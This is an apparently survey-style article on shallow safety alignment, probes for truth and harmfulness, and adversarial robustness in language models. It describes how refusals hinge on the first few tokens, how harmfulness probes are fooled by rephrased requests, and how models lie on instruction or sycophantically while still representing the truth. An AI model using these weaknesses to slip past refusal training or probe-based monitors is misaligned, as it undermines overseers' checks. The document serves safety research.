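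Changing the first words of a reply can be enough to make a model refuse, because pretraining has already taught it how refusals continue. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the test requests. When the experimenters started its replies with a stock refusal phrase, the share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%.

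Safety training can achieve a low loss by making a few opening phrases more likely. In fine-tuning on written examples, the examples rarely include an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on scored samples of its own replies. If it always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful start, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. Neither kind of training requires the model to tell harmful from harmless content later in a reply.

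Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an argument about gradients. Suppose that, once a refusal has begun, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that the gradient of the model's predicted probabilities at those positions is then smaller than

C √(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's scores. At a probability of 0.99 the limit is 0.14C, so later tokens teach the model little. This is the same weakening of the learning signal as in gradient starvation, except that the knowledge that makes the examples easy comes from pretraining.

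However, the theorem requires probabilities close to 1, and the ones Lyu and colleagues measured in two Llama models levelled off nearer 0.5. At 0.5 the limit is C, which rules nothing out. They say the measurements support a softer version of the assumption, since many wordings are possible at each point. The argument probably explains part of the concentration on early tokens, but the lack of training examples that recover from a harmful start also explains it, without any assumption about probabilities.

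### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that refuses only in its first words may still represent harmfulness well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the tags that follow it clustered by whether the model would refuse. At the earlier position, some harmless requests that the model refused still clustered with other harmless requests. Further training that made models accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness direction.

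The researchers' summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, describes a test in which they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The refusal direction may have had this effect only because "No" is also a word of refusal. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a mere tendency to refuse would have pushed the answer towards "No".

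Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated this kind of test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the replies from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a better-controlled version of the test, so the result varies between models.

Reblitz-Richardson also followed moral content and refusal through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. Three directions that separate moral from neutral texts formed early in pretraining. By the end of pretraining, they had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their final pretrained form, where 1 means identical. Fine-tuning then rotated them, which reduced the similarity to 0.757, and later stages of post-training did not rotate them further. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the closest equivalent in the base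 model. The paper contrasts this figure with 0.999, but that number compares stages of pretraining. The comparable figure for moral content is 0.757, which is still much higher than 0.155. Post-training mostly kept what the model had learned about morality in pretraining, but built the refusal decision almost from scratch.

Reblitz-Richardson exchanged activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs and measured how much of the full effect remained when the exchange covered only some moral directions. In OLMo, as the number of directions grew from 1 to 16, the share for moral judgment rose from 5% to 66%. The share for refusal reached 27% at three directions and then stayed between 22% and 24%, about what a single harm direction produced. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm, although the model represents much more. With 42 pairs, the difference between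 judgment and refusal is uncertain. OLMo also refuses few requests whose harm lies in their intent. Llama's refusals, unlike OLMo's, depended on moral content about as broadly as its judgments did.

### Harm signals later in the reply

Models' activations also still distinguish harmful from harmless conversations after a reply has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, sampling each reply every 25 tokens up to 500 tokens. A probe on the latest token of the reply did comparatively poorly. When the researchers inserted the role tag that normally opens the model's turn and probed the activations there, accuracy was above 99.5% across several model families. Harmful and harmless conversations also became easier to separate further into the reply.

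Probes for harmfulness can fail on unfamiliar inputs, but the contrast between the two positions is still informative. Zhang and colleagues think the signal is concentrated at this tag because safety training has repeatedly required the model to decide there whether to refuse. If so, the model learned where to assess harm as well as what counts as harmful, and the tag is a cue that accompanied the distinction in training. Information about harmfulness is available throughout the reply, but the model doesn't normally act on it.

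*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by a different method, comparing activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. Even when a model had failed to register a request as harmful, its activations usually showed signs of harm while it wrote the harmful reply. The extracted directions had the same structure in five model families, though the signal was weaker for one of the three kinds of disguised request tested.

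To connect the harmfulness and refusal directions, they then added a loss term that trained models to activate both on harmful requests and replies and neither on harmless ones. This reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. The method adds little new knowledge about harm, so its success suggests that much of the problem was that refusal didn't depend on what the models already represented about harm.

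Current models are still usually described as shallowly aligned. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) keeps the concentration on early tokens but changes what the model does there. It trains the model to write an assessment of the conversation before deciding whether to answer. The trained and untrained models then differ throughout the assessment, with the difference peaking near the decision and fading afterwards. The model still decides early, but its decision no longer depends on an opening phrase.

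### Ordering the examples from easy to hard

Another approach keeps the usual form of training but changes the order of the examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) does this with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself.

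The preference labels first had to be corrected because they did not reliably mark the distinction between safe and unsafe responses. In one widely used collection, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the label only meant that the other response was worse. In another, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators had rejected them for being less helpful. A model that learned these labels perfectly would still not learn the intended distinction.

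Kumar and colleagues scored the difficulty of each pair by comparing the untrained model's answer with the safe and the unsafe response. A pair was easy if the answer was more like the safe response than the unsafe one. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard and divided them into three stages. Within each stage, they drew pairs from a pool and gradually added harder ones to it. After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference copy.

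They applied it to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters that no longer had their original safety training. To measure depth, they took unsafe responses and calculated, for each token y at position t,

δ(t) = log p_before(y) − log p_after(y),

where the two probabilities come from the model before and after training. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the new method. In other words, standard training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely and the new method made it about 8,000 times less likely. Standard DPO evidently had some effect well beyond the first words.

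The improvement appeared at nearly every position, so the training was stronger overall as well as deeper. Replacing the reference copy after each stage also lets a model move further from where it started. A comparison that let standard DPO move the model equally far would show how much of the depth came from the order of the examples.

The results on three tests with unfamiliar harmful requests help separate the effects of the method's parts. The table gives the share of harmful responses, averaged over the tests and the three models.

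| Training | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 23.5 |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3 |
| Three stages with new reference copies, random order within each | 19.1 |
| Gradually growing pool, one stage | 13.9 |
| Three stages, new reference copies and growing pools | 9.9 |

Sorting the examples accounts for less than a third of the total improvement. The growing pool helped more, perhaps because the model keeps training on easier pairs while it learns harder ones.

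The gains extended to kinds of harm that were rare in training. Harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training requests, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for more common categories. The rate fell by about three quarters in both groups, though Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare categories. We would expect a similar proportional drop in both groups if the model had learned something general about harm instead of a separate rule for each category.

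Kumar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With standard DPO, larger models gave harmful responses more often. With the new method, between 2% and 8% of responses were harmful at every size, so its advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 percentage points in the smallest model to 29 in the largest. They trained each model only once, but if the pattern holds, a lack of capacity can't explain why standard DPO did so badly in the largest model.

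## What can a probe show about how well a distinction was learned?

Much of the evidence that models represent truth or harmfulness without acting on it comes from probes, so the strength of that evidence depends on what a probe's score means. A probe can score high by detecting something other than the intended distinction, or score low even though the model has learned it.

### Training a linear probe

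To probe for truth, researchers collect statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model without changing its weights. From one layer they record the activations at the last token, where attention can gather information from the whole statement. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activations μ from each statement's activations h, and then fit a list of weights w so that

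p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h − μ)))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Training adjusts only w, which is the truth direction for that layer. For statements about cities, they trained on 1,116 examples and tested on the other 478. The usual measure is AUROC, or AUC for short, where 0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

A probe can reach a high AUROC from wording alone. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to tell a small language model's lies from its honest answers, using 12 facts from one subject, such as geography, and then tested it on other subjects. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six pairs of subjects. But the paper warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers, which could be the same in every subject.

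A flexible enough probe could also learn to compute the feature itself from activations that carry only the words of a statement. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked for this by giving Llama 3.1 8B random weights and training four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the pretrained model. Pretraining must therefore have produced whatever the probes detected. That could still be a feature of the wording, since pretraining produces such features too.

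Even a probe that reads the intended feature can't show that the model uses it, as Elazar and colleagues found when they removed features from BERT.

### A baseline that uses only the words

We can allow for wording by measuring how well the text predicts the label without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor, and the best score that anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

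(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg calculated floors for several published probes, using classifiers that received only short sequences of letters and words from the input. The ceilings are unknown in these cases, so Garg set them to 1, which can only lower the share.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy from the words | Accuracy of the published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
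| Truth of negated translations, after training on statements about cities | 0.50 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| A user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The published scores are similar, but the words explain almost all of the result for user attributes and none of it for truth. Because the conversations in the user study were role-played to reveal the attribute, no probe could use this data to show that the model has a representation of its users, and the result doesn't show that the model lacks one.

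The floor also depends on how the test is set up. When the classifier was trained and tested on number comparisons, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 from the words alone, so a high probe score on those statements is hardly evidence that the network learned the distinction. The same training data was useful when the test used translations, because cues in the wording of number comparisons don't help with translations.

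Beating a floor rules out only the cues that the floor's classifier can learn. Garg's classifiers could not learn that "Paris" and "France" often occur together in ordinary text, but a pretrained model has learned this. A probe can therefore beat the floor by detecting how familiar a claim is, which usually correlates with truth.

### Harmfulness probes that learned the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes meant to detect harmful requests, using seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other collections,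 though its detailed results include smaller drops on harmless requests.

| Test collection | Contents | Accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmless | 79 to 95 | 4 to 21 |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0 to 31 | 69 to 99 |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0 to 43 | 56 to 99 |

The probes classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless, including the harmful ones. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would produce this pattern, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of commands. But as with the medical cases, a probe with a badly placed threshold could fail this test and still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

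Further tests support the view that the probes relied on phrasing. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was between 84% and 100% accurate on requests from the training collections. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified at least 83% correctly, but that is weaker evidence because these probes tended to classify any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless. The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless requests such as "How to kill a Python process".

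When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly 96% to 100% of the time on both harmful and harmless collections. The models could evidently make a distinction that the probes had failed to find. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can learn a shortcut like any other classifier. Training it on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label should help, as it did when researchers retrained the last layer of image networks.

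### Do truth directions carry over to other statements?

Pretraining can reward a model for forming a truth direction, but one direction may not work for every kind of claim. Bao and colleagues trained probes only on simple statements. With Llama 3.1 8B, these probes did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on trivia questions, and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. They also worked on questions whose answers depended on a passage in the prompt. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU.

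The probes also had some practical use. Llama's sampled answers to the trivia questions were correct 55% of the time, and those a probe classified as true were correct 64% of the time.

Negation was harder for the probes. Probes trained on plain statements transferred to negated ones on none of the six topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B and all six for the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass, and they tested each model at only one layer.

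A probe's results can depend heavily on the layer it is trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. They were apparently detecting whether the city and country belonged together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

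At layer 12, the direction that reverses with negation still explained about as much of the truth-related variance as the direction that doesn't. Bao and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B at layers 12 and 13, so some of the failures they attribute to weaker models may come from the choice of layer.

A model can also represent a distinction well even when a probe for it transfers poorly. A probe trained on statements counting the cities in lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, transferred well to the others but failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In those lies, the model had changed its answer to agree with a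 user who claimed expertise.

However, a single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. A general truth direction therefore existed, and the narrower probes had not found it. This is another case of underspecification, since a general direction and a specific one can separate statements of a single kind equally well.

Comparing probes' directions can also mislead. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions explained only 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions at this layer, but nearly all the variation in the activations lay in fewer than 100 of them, and the rest added noise to the comparison. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the activations varied along it, the similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer.

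They also tested whether changing the activations along these directions affected Llama 3.1 8B's answers to factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, while the general direction slightly lowered it. The model may not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it. But the effects were small, and the general direction also carried information about sycophancy, which may have interfered with a test of plain facts.

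### Models instructed to lie

If a model answers falsely on instruction, a truth probe might track either the facts or the answer the model is about to give. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements honestly, incorrectly, or without specifying how. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements dropped from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could still predict whether it would answer "True" or "False", including on compound statements and less tidy claims from other datasets.

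Long and colleagues infer that the model retains the facts and reverses the answer in its later layers. Their probes can't establish this because the researchers trained a separate set for each instruction. When a model reliably reverses its answers, a probe could predict the truth by detecting the upcoming answer and flipping it, so it would score as well as a probe that detects the truth directly. A better test would train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it under the deceptive one. If the probe detects the truth, it should still rank true statements above false ones, but if it detects the upcoming answer, the ranking should reverse.

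One result from Ying and colleagues suggests that a model still represents literal truth when told to pretend to be dishonest. They gave a model that instruction and labelled its true statements as lies, since these broke the instruction. A probe trained on those labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, meaning that it tended to classify true statements as lies, so it had apparently learned something about literal truth.

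### Probes retrained on altered statements

Most of these tests train a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another. If the probe fails, the model may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or it may separate them along a different direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues addressed this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) by training and testing each probe on statements altered in the same way. Retraining can find a new direction if there is one, so a failure after retraining is better evidence that the model no longer clearly separates true from false.

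They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The statements came from four datasets. One, called True-False, contains simple claims about subjects such as cities and animals. For MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they joined each question to a right or wrong answer. They then altered the statements in ways meant to preserve the meaning:

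- They introduced between one and five typing errors.
- They inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters.
- They rearranged the words to sound like Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They translated the statements into French or Spanish.
- They negated the statements and reversed the labels accordingly.

For each version, they measured how well a linear probe and a small neural network separated true statements from false ones. They also asked the model, after six worked examples, whether each statement was correct, and measured the probability it gave to "correct".

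Their measure of unfamiliarity was perplexity. For a statement with N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OLMo's training text is public, so Haller and colleagues could check perplexity against it. Sequences from the higher-perplexity versions of the statements tended to appear less often in the training text, with a correlation of −0.69.

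For Llama 3.1 8B on the True-False statements, the AUC of all three methods started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two kinds of probe and −0.64 for the model's own judgments. The neural-network probe's AUC fell more steeply on OpenBookQA (−0.77) and MMLU (−1.76). Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so their sign and rough order are more reliable than their size.

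They also report that larger models may be less robust. The True-False results give little support for this as a general rule.

| Model | Slope, neural-network probe | Slope, model's own judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
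| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The evidence on scale comes almost entirely from Llama 3.1 70B, whose own judgments were the most robust of the three Llama models. The choice of layers may explain why the probe results differ from those judgments. For most models, Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end and the last. The 70B model has 80 layers, so they skipped the middle of the network, including layer 33, which both Bao and colleagues and Ying and colleagues selected for Llama models of this size. They also chose the layer that worked best on unaltered text and used it for altered text too, so the probes would have missed a distinction that had moved to another layer.

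### Brittle knowledge or unreadable text?

The alterations may have made the statements harder to understand. If a typo turns "Iran" into "Iraq", no reader could recover the original claim, so we shouldn't blame the probe's failure on the model's representation of truth.

Haller and colleagues separately analyzed the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form. On these questions, the slope for the neural-network probe was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all the questions. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the decline, but this doesn't show that the model could read the altered versions. The model's own judgments also got worse, as we would expect if some of the meaning had been lost.

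The differences between subjects are also hard to interpret. Separability declined gently in sociology and steeply in world history, and more familiar subjects were not more robust. Haller and colleagues suggest from this that more training text may not help. But the five MMLU subjects with the longest statements also had the five steepest declines. Longer statements contain more stray punctuation, and the probe has to classify each statement from the activations at its final token alone.

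Translation is the best evidence against the objection, because it lowered the AUC considerably without garbling the sentences or raising their perplexity. However, an 8-billion-parameter model may know fewer facts in French, and the result also fits poorly with the idea that unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, lowers the AUC. Probes trained on plain statements often fail on negated ones, but negation did not raise perplexity or lower the AUC of retrained probes, so the distinction was still there and only its direction had changed.

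To settle the question, we would need a ceiling for the altered statements, meaning the best score anyone could achieve on them. Garg shows how much difference a ceiling can make, using small transformers that estimated an effect by combining the results of several studies. When Garg tested one of them on noisier studies, the variance explained by a probe for the total weight of the evidence fell from 64% to 40%. But the ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%, and the floor rose from 1% to 9%. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop came from the noisier data rather than a worse representation. Haller and colleagues did not measure how well people or a much stronger model could judge their altered statements, so we can't tell how much of the decline is due to the models' representations.

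### A weak signal can be a well-learned feature

The strength of a feature in the activations is also a poor guide to how well the network learned it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of each input, with a separate output for each feature, so training required all of them. In the simplest experiment, each input had 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

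Even so, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance of the activations in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so learning order explains part of it. A feature present in 10% of examples also accounted for less of the variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

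A feature can account for a tiny share of the variance in a network's activations and still be fully decodable. Suppose an easy feature moves the activations by +3 or −3 in one direction, and a hard feature moves them by +0.3 or −0.3 in another. The easy feature then accounts for 99% of the variance the two features produce. If the random noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.05, a probe can read both features almost without error. If the noise rises to 0.3, the probe can still read the easy feature almost without error, but its accuracy on the hard one drops to 84%.

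Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used the weak signal. They could reverse its answer about a feature for every test input, without affecting its answers about the other feature, by shifting the activations along that feature's direction, as Ravfogel and colleagues did for truth. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift.

Methods that keep only the directions with the most variance can miss a feature represented in weaker ones. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one, which needed at least four. Wang and colleagues relied on a plot of the strongest directions when they argued that models represent the structure of a request more than its meaning. Harmful requests and their harmless rewrites lay close together in that plot, but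 they would also lie close together if the model represented harmfulness in a direction with less variance.

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance than its colour did, although the networks learned colour first. In the simple networks, one combination of training settings produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. A probe could also read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so a strong signal does not prove learning.

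Even if a model learns a rare, complex distinction perfectly, it may represent the distinction weakly and come to rely on an easier cue when developers train it further. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned both an easy feature and a harder one, using labels that each feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

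## Does a robust version of a distinction need more capacity?

Lampinen and colleagues found that a small shift in activations can reverse a network's answer about a weakly represented feature, even when the network computes that feature perfectly on ordinary inputs. When a distinction matters for safety, someone may search for such a shift, for example by rewording a false report until a model accepts it.

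A classifier is adversarially robust if its answer stays correct under every change to the input up to a set size. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measures this with the robust error, the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong answer. The ordinary error counts only mistakes on unaltered inputs, so it can be close to zero while the robust error is close to 100%.

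### Many small changes that add up

An invented example, based on Schmidt and colleagues' simplest model, shows how this can happen. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers. In one class, each number averages either 1 or −1, and in the other class every average has the opposite sign. Each number also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5, so a single number gives almost no evidence of the class.

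A classifier can use a single training example as its weights. It multiplies each number in a new input by the corresponding number in the example, adds up the products, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. If the input and the example come from the same class, the total averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. If they come from opposite classes, it averages −10,000. The sign gives the wrong class for only about one input in 20,000.

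Now suppose an opponent can change each number by up to 0.5, a tenth of the noise. Random changes of this size would typically shift the total by only about 255, but the opponent can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the total the wrong way. The weights average about 4.07 in size, so the total moves by 0.5 × 10,000 × 4.07, or about 20,000, and the classifier gets almost every input wrong.

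### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks fail in this way because they use non-robust features, which are patterns that really do predict the class but that tiny changes can reverse. Gorton and Lewis describe the supporting experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a network would mistake them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a network on the result. This network learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the classes named in the labels.

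A non-robust feature lowers the training loss as much as a robust one that predicts the labels equally well. Ordinary training therefore does not favor the robust feature, and a network can learn a distinction that training requires without learning a robust version of it.

### The law of robustness

Capacity comes into this through a theorem. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. If L is 10, moving an input by 0.1 can change the output by as much as 1. For n examples of dimension d and a network with p parameters, the law is

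L ≥ √(nd/p),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise.

The proof starts with a single function and random labels of 1 and −1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry, so it can't be close to 1 on a large share of inputs and close to −1 on another large share. The smaller share is at most about e^(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters, once they are rounded, can compute roughly e^p different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

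With 1,000 examples of dimension 100, about 1,000 parameters are enough to fit the labels, but L is then at least 10. With 10,000 parameters this lower bound falls to 3.2, and with 100,000 it falls to 1. About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit, because they can store every training example and place a smooth bump around each one.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet, which has about 14 million images of some 200,000 numbers each. The relevant dimension is smaller than 200,000 because the pixels of a photograph depend on one another. Assuming it is about a hundredth of that, they estimated that a robust network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the networks then trained for robustness had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this reasoning "highly speculative". They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million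 parameters, within the range of those existing networks.

The law applies only if the labels contain noise and the network fits part of it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the network has learned what is predictable therefore avoids the conclusion. The law also assumes isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and obtained the weaker limit √(n/p), under which about n parameters might be enough. They note that networks with 10 to 100 million parameters can fit ImageNet robustly, which agrees better with the weaker limit than with the estimate of 10¹⁰ or more.

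The law's remaining assumption is that the weights are not enormous. Without this assumption, the law fails for some three-layer networks. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that the law holds, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size.

For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure, because multiplying all the scores by ten raises it without changing any answer. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. They proved that a large average distance also requires about nd parameters, and found that this distance grew with network width on two standard image datasets.

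The number of extra parameters needed also depends on how large a change the network has to withstand. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies networks that memorise a set of examples and give the same answer everywhere within some distance of each. The paper expresses this distance as a fraction ρ of its upper limit, half the gap between the closest two examples with different labels. For 10,000 examples of dimension 100, its formulas imply that robustness requires no extra parameters when ρ is below 0.000002. At ρ = 0.5, the number of parameters needed in the worst case is between about 2,700 and 6 million, compared with a few hundred for ordinary memorisation. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but the range of ρ that requires no extra parameters is clearly very small.

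### Robustness on new inputs can require more data

A smooth fit to the training examples does not guarantee robustness on new ones, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two open. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) has since linked them mathematically, but for all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, not for networks of a given size. Robustness on new inputs may be limited by too little data rather than too little capacity.

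The classifier with 10,000 weights becomes robust if its weights are an average of more training examples, with the signs of examples from the second class reversed. Averaging removes noise from the weights, and that noise had made the classifier easy for the opponent to fool.

| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy when each number can change by 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9 | 0 |
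| 4 | over 99.9 | 29 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

The classifier has the same number of weights in every row, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in their model, no learning method can avoid this need for data. One example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, whatever the dimension d. To withstand input changes of a fixed size, any method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d. With fewer examples, its robust error averages about one half, no better than giving the same answer every time.

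How much data a classifier needs to be robust can also depend on its form. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second data model in which every number is 1 or −1, much as the pixels in scanned digits are nearly all black or white. Classifiers that only add up weighted numbers again needed many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounded each number to 1 or −1 did not, because rounding removes small changes before they can add up.

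Their experiments included a network trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It fitted the training images completely, even when an opponent could alter them, but its accuracy on new images was about 87% without alterations and 47% with them. The network evidently had enough capacity to fit the training data robustly, though a larger one might have generalised better.

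### Superposition as a source of weakness

Superposition connects capacity to robustness more directly. Suppose that 50 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. On ordinary inputs, few of the 50 are present together, so the interference is small enough to ignore. But an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the apparent strength of the target.

Gorton and Lewis tested this by training 30 versions of Elhage and colleagues' small network, each of which had to store 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. As in the original experiments, rarer features led to more superposition. Gorton and Lewis then looked for the input change, limited to 10% of the average input's length, that most damaged the reconstruction. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable,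 except that vulnerability dipped where they stored features in opposite pairs.

Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison. So Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making networks more robust changes how many features they store. They trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and altered inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than networks trained on ordinary inputs with the same sparsity. In this setting robustness requires capacity, because a network of fixed width becomes robust partly by storing fewer features.

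For ResNet18, a standard image network, the researchers had only indirect evidence. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, as we would expect if those networks had less superposition. But robust training might simplify the activations in some other way, and the researchers could not change superposition directly in this kind of network.

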